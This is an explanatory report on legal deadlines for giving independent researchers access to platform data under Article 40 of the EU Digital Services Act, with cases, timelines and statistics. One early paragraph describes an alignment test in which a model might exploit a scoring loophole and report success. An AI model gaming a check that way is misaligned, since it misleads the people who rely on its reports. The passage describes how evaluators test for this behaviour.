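# Statutory deadlines for giving independent researchers access to platforms and AI systems

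## What a law with an access deadline contains

An access law requires a company or public body to give outsiders data or system access that they could not otherwise get. Some access laws also set a deadline for the company or an authority to act, and a penalty for missing it. The main example is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which gives researchers access to data from the largest online platforms and search engines. Other laws cover health records and bank accounts. Access to artificial intelligence is a newer subject. People outside the companies that develop the most capable models want to test them, but they can usually do so only if the developer agrees.

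### Why outsiders want access, and why the date matters

A platform records what it shows each user, but outsiders can see little beyond their own screens. Many platforms publish figures on the foreign interference or hateful content they have detected, but Klinger, Ohme and Seiling (2026) point out in *Open Sesame?* that until recently nobody could verify those figures independently. Changes that a company makes to its product under pressure are similarly hard to check. In August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for teenagers in the United States. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who outside the company will be able to determine whether such measures work.

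Some research loses much of its value after a known date. In April 2024 Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit organisation in Berlin, asked X, formerly Twitter, for public data on political debate before elections in EU countries. According to heise online's *Data access for researchers*, X repeatedly asked questions but made no decision. DRI applied again in January 2025 to study the German federal election, then went to court with the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a litigation group. On 6 February the Berlin Regional Court ordered X to open its public data. According to GFF's *X Prevents Research on Potential Election Interference*, the court reasoned that waiting would thwart the project because the time just before the vote was crucial. X objected, and DRI had still received nothing when the election passed. The court later lifted its order because DRI had gone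 to court too late for the case to count as urgent.

The DSA requires platforms to give access to public data "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. DRI therefore had no date after which X was clearly late, and the months it spent waiting for a decision counted against DRI. Before the 2026 Hungarian election, DRI set X its own strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. A Berlin appeals court ordered access on 17 February, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), an account from the winning side. The order took effect immediately, ahead of the vote on 12 April, according to Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026).

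Late data still have some value. The appeals court accepted a request that covered three months before the Hungarian vote and roughly three months after it, and a study of a past election can inform the next one. But when data arrive late, researchers cannot warn anyone while a warning could still change something.

Tests of AI models go out of date in a similar way. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can lose that status when better ones appear, even if it hasn't changed. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model does what its developers and users intend, including when it has no sign that anyone is checking. For example, an evaluator might set a programming task with a loophole in the scoring and record whether the model solves the task or exploits the loophole and reports success. A capability test would measure only whether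 the model can solve the task.

Developers now replace their leading models within months. If an external evaluator (a person or body outside the developer that tests its models) gets access only after the replacement, the findings describe a model that many users have already stopped using. The findings are still some evidence about the successor if the developer built both models in similar ways, but they come too late to affect the decision to release or adopt the tested model.

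### How voluntary access shrank

For about two decades, researchers worked largely with what platforms chose to offer. Twitter was the most generous, and its application programming interface (API), which lets programs request data automatically, was mostly free to researchers for more than ten years. Qualifying academics could retrieve 10 million tweets a month and search the full archive, according to Computing's *Twitter confirms*.

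After Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company announced in February 2023 that it would end free access to its API, and it launched paid tiers in March (The Verge, *Twitter just closed the book on academic research*, 2023). Prices ran as high as $210,000 a month (Nieman Lab, *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing*, 2023). Akın Ünver, a computational social scientist, was using live Twitter data to help direct earthquake relief in Turkey and Syria when he learned of the February announcement (Nature, *Researchers scramble as Twitter plans to end free data access*). A few months later Reddit restricted its own API, targeting AI companies that trained models on its data, but researchers lost access too (Windwehr and Selinger, *Can we fix access to platform data?*, 2024).

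Meta's CrowdTangle, which let researchers and newsrooms follow what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram, declined more slowly. Meta limited the tool over several years and stopped accepting new users. NPR's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024) reports that the European Commission and a bipartisan group of US lawmakers called a closure before the 2024 US election risky. Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024 and pointed researchers to its replacement, the Meta Content Library. Meta considers the library more comprehensive, but NPR called it more limited. Meta's notice *CrowdTangle* (2024) says the library is designed to help meet new regulatory requirements, so legislation was partly responsible for the replacement of a voluntary tool.

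Windwehr and Selinger note that even in the earlier period, the free tools covered only part of the public data, and platforms withheld deleted posts, the reasons for deletion and their internal policies. Klinger and colleagues add that access often depended on knowing someone inside a company or having money to buy data from opaque brokers. Lawmakers who wanted to improve access therefore had to both restore the access to public data that researchers had lost and open internal data that they had never had.

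The case for a legal duty was that a company granting access as a favour could withdraw it when its management or the industry's habits changed, and that companies did not have to offer comparable data. Without outside evidence, regulators also could not easily tell whether platforms were obeying the new rules. The EU has gone furthest. In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created powers to set up a scheme for research into online safety, but decisions about its design are still outstanding. A taskforce there concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). In the United States, a bipartisan bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, is back before the Senate.

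### Which outsiders a law lets in

"Outside scrutiny" can refer to four groups of people with different powers and loyalties.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, lets regulators demand the data they need to check compliance and require a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. They may use the data only to monitor and assess compliance, so their access does little to help a scientist studying a different question.

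The DSA requires the largest platforms to undergo a yearly audit by an outside auditor, who examines them against a set standard. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduces the latest round of reports. The audited company pays the auditor, and rules on independence limit the resulting conflict of interest but do not remove it.

Some businesses obtain data on behalf of a customer. A budgeting app, for example, reads a bank account with the account holder's consent and can access only that person's data. It is a commercial product and is not designed to find out how the bank treats customers in general.

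An independent researcher studies a company's product without being employed, paid or chosen by that company. The DSA also requires independence from commercial interests in general. Disclosing a commercial interest does not satisfy this requirement, according to *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide for applicants from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers who want non-public data must commit to publishing their results free of charge. This commitment is a large part of the reason for giving them access, because it lets everyone read the answers to questions the researchers chose.

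### The six parts

Any access law has to settle who may request access, what they may see, who must provide it, who decides on requests, when the time limit starts and stops running, and what happens if it expires. A weakness in one of these provisions can make the others ineffective.

The rules on who may request data vary even within one article of the DSA, which requires affiliation to a research organisation for access to non-public data but not for access to public data. A law can define the data applicants may see with a closed list or a general test. Under the DSA's test, the data must be necessary for, and proportionate to, research on "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or public health. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) contains the detailed procedure and gives examples of such data, including recommendation data and the results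 of experiments on new features before launch. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but researchers may also request data the catalogues omit.

The law usually sets a threshold for who must provide access. Under the DSA, a platform must have 45 million monthly users in the EU and then be formally designated by the European Commission. Either a public authority or the company itself can decide whether to grant a request. Under the DSA, a national authority called the Digital Services Coordinator decides on requests for non-public data, while platforms decide on requests for public data. Letting the company decide saves a step, but it gives the initial decision to the party with the most reason to refuse.

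Small differences in wording can greatly change when the period starts. Under the delegated regulation, it starts when an application is submitted. Under the EU's regulation on health data, published on EUR-Lex, it starts when a complete application is received, so any missing document delays it. The law should define the end of the period just as carefully, because a company can open an account for a researcher without supplying anything the researcher can use. The delegated regulation partly addresses this by requiring platforms to provide codebooks and other documents needed to understand the data.

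The consequence of missing a deadline depends on who misses it. Under the health regulation, a company that fails in its duties as a data holder, the party that must hand over the data, risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A Digital Services Coordinator that needs more time than the delegated regulation allows must give the researcher its reasons and a new date, but the regulation sets no fine for the delay.

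### One request from start to finish

The following law and request are invented, with round numbers.

| Part | Answer in the invented law |
|---|---|
| Who may ask | Researchers at universities and non-profit bodies, independent of the company |
| What they may see | Any data on how the platform recommends content |
| Who must provide it | Video platforms above a set number of users |
| Who decides | A national authority |
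| When the clock starts and stops | The authority has 60 days from a complete application. The platform then has 30 days from the authority's order to give usable access. It may object within 10 days, which stops its clock until the authority rules, within a further 10 days |
| What happens if it runs out | The platform pays €50,000 for each day of delay |

A political scientist wants to know which candidates a platform recommended to young voters before a parliamentary election on 6 September. She applies for access on 2 March. A week later the authority tells her that she has left out a data-security plan. The authority's time limit starts only when she supplies the plan on 16 March. It approves the request on 13 May, two days before its deadline, and on the same day orders the platform to give access by 12 June.

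On 22 May the platform objects that the raw recommendation logs would expose trade secrets, which pauses its deadline with 21 days left. On 1 June the authority rules that the researcher may see the logs, but only in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where researchers can analyse data but not take it away. The countdown resumes that day, and the platform's new deadline is 22 June.

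On that day the platform sends her a login, but it gives her only one month of logs, with no explanation of the columns. The platform believes it has complied, but the authority disagrees because the law requires usable access, and the penalty starts to accrue on 23 June. The platform delivers the full logs and a codebook on 2 July, ten days late, and owes €500,000.

The researcher has waited 122 days, and the penalty covered only ten of them. Completing the application took 14 days, the decision took 58, and the delivery period, including the objection, lasted 40. She still has nine weeks before the election. If it had been on 14 June, the data would have arrived too late even if the platform had met its deadline.

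### Decision deadlines and delivery deadlines

The invented law contains two kinds of time limit. A decision deadline limits how long an authority may take to approve or reject an application. A delivery deadline limits how long the company holding the data may take to provide usable access. An authority may miss its deadline because it has too few staff, while a company may miss its deadline because it benefits from delay. A daily penalty can make delay less attractive to a company, but it does not solve an authority's staff shortage.

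A deadline for deciding on a researcher's request and a deadline for delivering the data are each weak without the other. If a law has only a decision deadline, a researcher can win approval promptly and then wait indefinitely for data. If it has only a delivery deadline, the company's time limit may never begin, because nobody has to issue the order that starts it.

The DSA's delegated regulation gives a Digital Services Coordinator 80 working days, about 16 weeks, to decide on a request for non-public data. Neither the regulation nor the DSA sets a fixed number of days for delivering the data. The Coordinator sets a date in each request, and Article 40 requires only that the period be "reasonable".

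The health regulation sets deadlines for both the decision and the delivery of the data. The authority normally has three months to decide. The data holder then has up to three months to send the records to the authority, which has two months from receiving them to make them available to the researcher. The three months for the decision are therefore only part of the total time allowed, and the regulation also permits extensions.

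## Requesting non-public platform data in the EU

Paragraphs 4 to 11 of Article 40 of the DSA and the European Commission's delegated regulation govern how researchers obtain non-public platform data. They set deadlines for nearly every step except delivery of the data.

According to the Weizenbaum Institute, a research centre in Berlin, this route covers clearly internal material, such as personalised recommendation histories and company documents. It also covers data that may be public but that platforms do not supply to researchers. Every EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, but the one in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision on an application.

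For most platforms that country is Ireland. According to the *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then on the Commission's list. The Commission added Reddit, Roblox and, as a search engine, ChatGPT in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

### What an application must prove

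The delegated regulation took effect on 29 October 2025, and researchers could then apply through the Commission's online portal, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). A "vetted researcher" is an applicant whom a Coordinator has approved for one project. Researchers apply for this status and the data in the same application.

Article 40(8), reproduced in Prighter's *Article 40 Data access and scrutiny*, sets seven conditions. The European Commission's delegated regulation describes the evidence a Coordinator should look for.

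| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | An employment contract or similar document for each team member |
| Independence from commercial interests | A declaration covering the project |
| Disclosure of funding | The funder, amount, type and duration, and whether the funder has already awarded the money |
| Ability to protect the data | A list of the risks and of the technical, legal and organisational measures against them |
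| Necessary and proportionate data and time frames | A description of the data and format, with reasons why the project needs them |
| Research on systemic risks or on measures against them | A description of the planned research |
| Free publication of the results | A commitment from each team member |

If other sources offer the same data, the applicant must explain why those sources are inadequate, for example because their data are unreliable. A project that uses personal data also needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Its researchers must show that they have assessed the risks to the people whose data they use, which they can do with a formal data protection impact assessment or in another way.

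Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán adds some requirements. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, it tells applicants to check first whether public data would meet their needs, and it assesses only documents in English or Irish. It also expects a separate application for each platform, so a researcher comparing how TikTok and YouTube treated the same election would need two approvals and could get only one. A colleague who joins the team after it has applied also needs a new application.

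### The Coordinator's 80 working days

A researcher in the EU can apply directly to the platform's Coordinator or to the Coordinator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the application. This assessment does not bind the platform's Coordinator. Coimisiún na Meán encourages researchers to apply in their own country because it expects many applications and considers a national authority better placed to judge, for example, whether a local institute counts as a research organisation.

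The 80 working days for the decision start when the application is submitted. The European Commission's definition of an application includes one submitted to the researcher's own Coordinator, so the initial assessment appears to count toward the 80 days.

By the end of that period, the platform's Coordinator must either send the platform a reasoned request, which is a formal order to give the researcher specified data by a specified date, or tell the researcher why it will not. The Coordinator may extend the deadline "in duly justified cases", for example when an application involves a transfer of personal data outside the EU or a risk to the EU's security. The delegated regulation does not limit the length of an extension or treat the Coordinator's silence as approval.

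Coordinators can consult independent experts and data protection authorities before they decide. In Ireland, section 187 of the *Broadcasting Act 2009* (Law Reform Commission, 2009) also lets the regulator demand more information at any time before it decides. The section does not pause the 80-day period while the researcher answers, so each round of questions leaves the regulator less time to decide and more reason to extend the period.

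### What the platform receives

The reasoned request states when access must begin and end, and how the platform must provide it. The platform might transfer the data to the researchers or let them work in a secure processing environment, run by the platform or a third party. If the Coordinator chooses a secure environment, it must obtain documents showing that the operator gives each researcher an individual login, keeps records of access and provides enough computing power for the project.

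The platform may not add conditions that hinder the research, such as banning standard analytical tools or requiring researchers to delete data early, unless the reasoned request specifies them. It must notify the Coordinator within three working days of giving access.

The end date can matter as much as the start date. According to Coimisiún na Meán, the rules contain no express procedure for extending access, so a researcher who needs more time must submit a new application. If a request grants access from 1 March to 31 August and the platform delivers the data on 1 May, the researcher loses two of the six months, and the rules provide no clear way to get them back. A law could avoid this by granting access for a fixed period that starts on the day of delivery.

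Vetted researchers may use the data only for the approved project and may not show it to a journal's peer reviewers.

### How a platform can object

A platform has 15 days from receiving the reasoned request to ask the Coordinator to change it. Article 40(5) allows this amendment request on only two grounds:

- The platform does not have access to the data.
- Giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of the service or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets.

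In either case, the platform must propose another way of giving access, or other data that would serve the same purpose, rather than simply refuse.

If a platform claims not to have the data, the Coordinator checks whether it has substantiated the claim and whether the problem is permanent. The data might not exist, or encryption might prevent the platform from reading them. If the platform claims that access would create a vulnerability, the Coordinator considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how much the conditions of access already reduce it. A platform worried about trade secrets has a weaker case when researchers can see the data only in a secure processing environment. According to the delegated regulation's preamble, commercial considerations can justify tighter conditions but not an automatic refusal.

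Neither ground mentions users' privacy. The Coordinator is supposed to have dealt with privacy issues during vetting, which helps explain why it asks for so much evidence then.

The Coordinator has 15 days to decide on the amendment request, even if it asks either side for more information. A platform that disagrees with the decision has five working days to propose mediation, which the Coordinator may decline. If the Coordinator accepts, it and the platform must agree on a mediator and begin within 20 working days of the proposal. The mediation may last up to 40 working days, and the platform pays for it. The mediator can end the mediation early if either party asks or if someone is not negotiating in good faith.

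The researcher has no right to take part, although the Coordinator may invite them. If the parties agree, the Coordinator takes the agreement into account and changes the reasoned request where appropriate. If they do not agree, the Coordinator's earlier decision stands.

### The calendar

The table applies these limits to a hypothetical application that a researcher submits on Monday 11 January 2027. In this example, everyone uses all the time available and there are no public holidays. The delegated regulation sets its limits in working days, but the two 15-day limits come from the DSA itself, which refers only to "days", so they include weekends.

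| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher submits the application | None | 11 January |
| Coordinator sends the reasoned request | 80 working days | 3 May |
| Platform makes an amendment request | 15 days | 18 May |
| Coordinator decides on the amendment request | 15 days | 2 June |
| Platform proposes mediation | 5 working days | 9 June |
| Mediation begins | 20 working days | 7 July |
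| Mediation ends | 40 working days | 1 September |

The working days add up to 145, or 29 weeks. With the other 30 days, the total is 233 calendar days, just over 33 weeks. Irish public holidays would add about another week.

Many requests should take less than 33 weeks. If the platform accepts the reasoned request, the procedure ends after 16 weeks, and if the Coordinator refuses mediation, it ends after about 20. But 33 weeks is not a maximum, because the Coordinator can extend the deadline for its first decision without limit and either side can go to court. The total also excludes the time for delivering the data. If the Coordinator gave the platform another 30 days after the mediation, the researcher would receive the data on 1 October, more than 37 weeks after applying. Anyone who needs data before an election should therefore allow at least nine months, plus time to prepare the application.

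### Whether an objection pauses the duty to deliver

Neither Article 40 nor the delegated regulation contains a clause that suspends delivery during an amendment request, a mediation or a lawsuit. In the calendar above, for example, if the reasoned request of 3 May had set a delivery date 60 days later, the data would have been due on 2 July, before the mediation began.

The gap is small for amendment requests, because the Coordinator has to answer within 15 days and Article 40(6) lets it set a "new period to comply" in its answer. An amendment request can therefore change the delivery date only if the Coordinator agrees.

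The rules are less clear about mediation, and a platform could argue that it need not deliver the data until mediation ends. According to the delegated regulation's preamble, the time limits exist to stop mediation from prolonging the process indefinitely, which suggests that the drafters expected some delay. When mediation fails, the Coordinator must notify the platform that the Coordinator's earlier decision "shall be considered valid", and a platform might infer that the decision had no force until then.

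The argument that mediation does not suspend the delivery date seems stronger. The Coordinator does not have to take part in mediation and is not bound by its outcome, so it would be odd if a platform could suspend an order merely by proposing it. Under the Irish statute, once the regulator has issued a reasoned request, the platform "shall provide access", and section 187 makes no exception for pending disputes. A Coordinator could prevent the disagreement by stating, in its decision on the amendment request, whether the delivery date still applies during mediation.

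Either side may also go to court before, during or after mediation. Coimisiún na Meán notes that the EU rules give platforms no express right to appeal against a reasoned request or to refuse it. But *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note from the Irish law firm Matheson, points to the appeal routes in the Irish broadcasting statute. A platform that thinks a researcher is entitled to no data may have to appeal as soon as it receives the reasoned request, and the time limits are tight. Under Article 40 and the delegated regulation, filing a lawsuit does not suspend the duty to deliver the data. Irish law determines whether an Irish court could pause delivery while it hears the case, and this may well be one of the first questions a platform raises.

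### The first year

Goanta and Iamnitchi's *If at first you don't succeed* describes how two computer scientists and a lawyer at two Dutch universities applied on 28 October 2025, as the portal opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok might have helped candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tools did not reliably supply, and for non-public data, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

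The team was well prepared by academic standards. Two members had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 would work, and their security plans followed the standards of their successful grant applications. They applied through the Dutch Coordinator. Coimisiún na Meán refused the application on 19 February 2026, after 114 days, or almost exactly 80 working days.

The application failed five of the seven conditions. The Irish regulator found too little evidence on commercial independence, on security and confidentiality, on the need for the data and time frames, and on how the team would publish results without exposing personal data. The researchers worked full-time at their universities but had not proved their affiliation, because they had sent documents in a language the regulator does not accept.

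Germany's Coordinator, the Koordinierungsstelle für digitale Dienste, received eight applications in 2025. Researchers withdrew six of them to take the simpler route for public data. One team withdrew its application and submitted a revised version, which the German authority forwarded to the platform's Coordinator on 29 December.

By 19 May 2026 the Coordinators had received 49 applications across the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and their subjects included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. The Irish regulator had expected far more. In its spring 2025 survey of 116 researchers, 103 planned to apply within a year of the opening and expected to submit 602 applications, 448 of them in the first six months. The 49 applications received from all researchers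 in nearly seven months were about a ninth of the 448 expected from those 103 alone. The survey spread through personal networks and measured intentions before anyone had seen the application form, so some shortfall was likely. The size of the gap still suggests that many researchers found the procedure harder than they had expected, or decided to let others go first.

No application had succeeded by mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026) summarised the talk on 16 September. The report is second-hand, but Weller was in a good position to know because GESIS advises applicants. Anyone can check for a first approval, because Coordinators must publish an overview of every reasoned request in the portal.

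The dates suggest that the decision deadline has not been a firm limit. For an application submitted on 19 May, 80 working days ended around 10 September, so the original period had expired for all 49 applications by the time of Weller's talk. Unless the researchers had withdrawn, the Coordinator must have refused each application, or extended or missed its deadline. The published figures do not show how many applications had each outcome. Weller described Coordinators questioning researchers over several rounds before considering approval, which fits with frequent extensions.

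### Why applications fail or stall

Academics tend to prepare an application as they would a grant proposal, which Goanta and Iamnitchi now think was their own main mistake. A grant proposal is mostly meant to persuade other academics, but under Article 40 researchers ask an authority to issue an order that someone could challenge in court, so the authority needs documents that would hold up there. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Most researchers do not have ready contacts in all of these roles, and a team from several universities also needs contracts about who is liable if data leak.

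Goanta and Iamnitchi learned that Irish law, not Dutch administrative law as they had assumed, would govern the decision on an application made to the Dutch Coordinator, because the DSA does not harmonise national administrative procedure. The Dutch assessment was only an opinion. Researchers who follow the Irish regulator's advice and apply at home must therefore still prepare their documents for a decision under Irish law.

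Early applicants also had little guidance. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the regulator's instructions for applicants on 20 February 2026, one day after the refusal. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that they had applied too soon. Later applicants have the guidance, but the portal does not publish refusals, so they may repeat earlier mistakes unless refused researchers describe their own cases.

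Applications queue at the Irish regulator because so many platforms are based in Ireland. In the Irish survey, the seven services that researchers most wanted to study all had their EU base there, and 317 of the 448 applications expected in the first six months concerned Irish-based services. An incomplete application delays the applicants by months and takes up time that the regulator could spend on others. The regulator has a dedicated team that includes academics, but Goanta and Iamnitchi say that national authorities face considerable limits on their resources.

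German figures give some idea of the staffing problem. When drafting its law to implement the DSA, the German government estimated that its Coordinator would need about 70 specialist posts. At the end of 2025 the Coordinator, the Koordinierungsstelle für digitale Dienste, had filled 30 of its 34 positions, and those staff handled all its DSA work, not only research access. Sharing the initial assessments among national authorities helps, but the final decisions are still concentrated in Ireland.

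Funding is another obstacle. The law does not require researchers to have funding before they apply, but they must disclose any they have. The Coordinator can accept that a funder is still considering their proposal. However, researchers need money for legal advice, staff time and secure computing before they know whether they will receive any data. In the Irish survey, 58% of respondents named secure and stable funding as a barrier, making it the most common answer. Only 16% had full funding for their planned applications, and 20% said that their funding was still in progress or depended on getting the data. Funders may hesitate to pay for a project without data, while the Coordinator asks for details of the funding and proof that the team can protect the data. Only 39% of respondents had access to a secure processing environment.

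Applicants must also describe data they have never seen. The platforms' data catalogues are meant to help, but Weller called them underdeveloped and highly superficial. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) found large differences between them. Meta and Google mostly link to existing datasets and interfaces. TikTok, Amazon and Temu provide tables that favour numerical measures. Zalando offers the widest range, including the results of product experiments and documents on content moderation.

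Researchers may request data that a catalogue omits, but a sparse catalogue makes it harder to prove that the data are necessary and proportionate. If researchers do not know which fields a company records, they may ask for too much and fail the proportionality test, or ask for data that do not exist and give the platform grounds to request an amendment.

The DSA and the delegated regulation do not define "data" either. Annabell examined ten responses to a draft of the regulation from companies that together ran 15 of the 25 designated services. Amazon and Booking.com wanted the word to cover only raw quantitative datasets, whereas X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta argued that platforms should not have to create new data, for example by building tools to log something they do not already record. Annabell is concerned that narrow definitions suit computational research and exclude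 disciplines that work with documents and other qualitative material.

Under the definition that Amazon and Booking.com proposed, TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines would probably not have counted as data. The final regulation suggests a broader meaning, since its examples include users' engagement histories, advertising prices and records of changes to moderation systems. Meta's objection has more support in the text, because a platform can seek an amendment when the requested data do not exist. It is unclear whether this applies to a table that the platform has never compiled but could easily produce from its records.

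### The case for strict vetting

Regulators have to protect people who did not agree to take part in the research. Records of what someone watched, shared and reported can reveal their politics, health or sexuality. In the Irish survey, 53% of respondents expected to request individual records with names replaced by codes, and 34% expected to request data that directly identify people. Both are personal data under the GDPR. A Coordinator can end access for a researcher who no longer meets the conditions, but it cannot recall data that have already leaked.

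Privacy law also gives other authorities a role. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) on 17 September 2026. The guidelines call on Coordinators and data protection authorities to consult each other when their work overlaps. But they have no section on Article 40, so national authorities still have to settle many details of research access. The German Coordinator and data protection authorities have drawn up joint checklists for research access applications.

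According to Bruns's summary of Weller's talk, platforms also argued during the drafting of the rules that their data were highly sensitive, that researchers would handle them carelessly, and that researchers should be accountable for any misuse. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell data to customers. These sales weaken the claim that outsiders cannot handle platform data safely, although the internal records available under Article 40(4) may be more sensitive than the data platforms sell.

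Disclosing trade secrets, such as how a platform ranks posts or prices advertisements, could help its competitors, and details of its moderation systems could help people evade them. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, which partly addresses the first risk. Coimisiún na Meán also expects applicants to consider confidentiality agreements when they ask for commercially sensitive data.

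Coimisiún na Meán also has legal reasons to wait for a very strong first case. The law firm Matheson describes the procedure as unusually hard for a regulator because it involves more parties than normal, several areas of law and continuing oversight after the researcher gets access. The firm expects case law to develop quickly. If a platform overturned an early reasoned request because the regulator had accepted weak evidence, later applicants would suffer too.

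Although they were refused access themselves, Goanta and Iamnitchi broadly accept the high standard. They argue that research on threats to elections and fundamental rights may involve the most sensitive social media data, and that citizens would be disappointed if access came without strict safeguards. They also doubt that ordinary academic publication will suit every project, because reviewers cannot see the data and other scientists cannot easily repeat the analysis.

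The DSA requires security measures "corresponding to each request", and the Irish regulator accepts that anonymous, aggregated data could pose a lower risk than personal or commercially sensitive data. A Coordinator can therefore require less security when the data are less sensitive. But the procedure has no fast track, so a researcher who wants monthly totals must meet the same seven conditions, and may wait the same 80 working days for an answer, as one who wants the viewing histories of a million people.

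## Public platform data in the EU

Researchers who need only data that users can already see on a platform can apply directly to the platform instead of to a Coordinator. Article 40(12) of the DSA requires the platform to give them access "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible. The data include posts on public pages and their numbers of views, reactions, shares and comments.

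Researchers face fewer conditions for access to public data than for non-public data. They must still meet the rules on commercial independence, funding, data security and necessity, but they do not have to belong to a research organisation or promise to publish free of charge. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Keller, Ohme and colleagues, 2025) explains that they can also live anywhere in the world, because the law restricts only the subject of the research, which must contribute to the understanding of systemic risks in the EU.

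Article 40(12) is a single sentence, and it leaves out most of the procedure that governs access to non-public data. It sets no number of days. No authority vets the applicant or orders the platform to provide the data, and a rejected applicant has no set route of appeal. The company therefore decides who may study it, using its own application form. Scott and Seiling (2025), in *In Critical Condition*, counted 11 required fields on X's form and 53 questions on Meta's, including the applicant's date of birth. They argue that long forms burden researchers who want to compare several platforms, while very short ones invite incomplete applications.

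### How long platforms take to decide

The DSA40 Data Access Tracker is an online questionnaire in which researchers report what happened to their applications. The Weizenbaum Institute and the European New School of Digital Studies run the project behind it. The waiting times below are tracker averages published by Klinger and colleagues, who work on that project. The acceptance rates come from TikTok's and YouTube's own reports under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation.

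| Platform | Average time to a decision | Accepted, second half of 2024 | Accepted, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 69 days (17 cases) | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| TikTok | 32 days (13 cases) | 34% | 76% |
| YouTube | 13 days (3 cases) | 33% | 61% |

The waiting times are rough estimates, and three cases are too few to support any conclusion about YouTube. Researchers choose whether to report, and those with a bad experience may be more likely to do so. On the other hand, averages of decided applications leave out those that a platform never answered, so the real wait could be longer. Scott and Seiling, drawing on the same project, report that platforms decided most applications within one or two months but took more than 200 days to respond to some. A two-month wait may not matter to someone studying last year's posts, but someone studying an election campaign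 could still be waiting when it ends.

X describes its own speed more favourably. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which found X in breach of Article 40(12), the company claimed to respond to 96.4% of applicants within a certain number of days, which the released text omits. Even if the claim is correct, it does not contradict the tracker, because a first response can be a request for more information.

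Acceptance rates roughly doubled at both TikTok and YouTube between the two half-years. Neither company reported its common reasons for rejection, so the increase may reflect looser vetting or researchers learning what to write in their applications. X's acceptance rate was far lower at first. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports a rate of 4.7% in May 2024, when X had not yet decided every application. Conference notes on snurb.info report that X rejected about three quarters of applications.

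For *Post-Post-API Age*, Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025) collected 180 survey responses through academic associations and research networks. Of the 31 respondents who had applied to X, nine had succeeded, nine had failed and 13 had no decision. TikTok had rejected ten of its 21 applicants and accepted none. YouTube had accepted five of 11 and rejected none. The survey ran while CrowdTangle was still available, so most of the answers probably predate the companies' figures, which would partly explain why the two differ for TikTok.

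Many respondents had never applied because they did not know they could. Twenty-two gave this reason for Google Search and 17 for LinkedIn. A deadline for answering applications does not help these researchers unless the platform must also publicise how to apply.

### What researchers receive

Even an approved researcher may have to wait for data. Meta, for example, requires a legal agreement. The head of a large US research lab told Mimizuka and colleagues that negotiations between his university's lawyers and Meta's had probably taken several weeks, perhaps a few months. A law that counted only the days until the platform's decision would leave out this delay.

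Mimizuka and colleagues interviewed 19 researchers between October 2024 and February 2025, and most of those who had access struggled to use it. TikTok's interface returned frequent server errors. One researcher could in theory download 100,000 videos a day but never came close to that number. Another asked for all the videos a politician had posted in one month. The politician's profile showed 12, but the first query returned 10 and a repeat of it returned 9.

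Researchers had other complaints about Meta's tool. It required them to install special network software, confirm their identity several times and work inside a virtual environment, and one researcher called it "barely usable". It also left out Facebook pages with fewer than 15,000 likes or followers and profiles with fewer than 25,000 followers. These thresholds may suit the United States, but they can exclude prominent politicians in a small country.

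Nineteen volunteers are too few to show how common these problems are, and TikTok was fixing some of them at the time. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe a more systematic test with similar results. Their team ran dummy accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US presidential and 2025 German federal elections, recorded every post the services recommended to those accounts, then requested the same posts through the official research tools.

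Instagram's follower threshold alone removed about half of the posts that users had seen. The tools also took up to four days to add new material, so they never captured Stories and live streams, which disappear after 24 hours. TikTok's research tool supplied only 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a user's browser, and for an Instagram post, researchers got 100 of 236. The missing fields included labels showing that the platform had moderated a post or reduced its reach, which are among the few public traces of the platform's own decisions.

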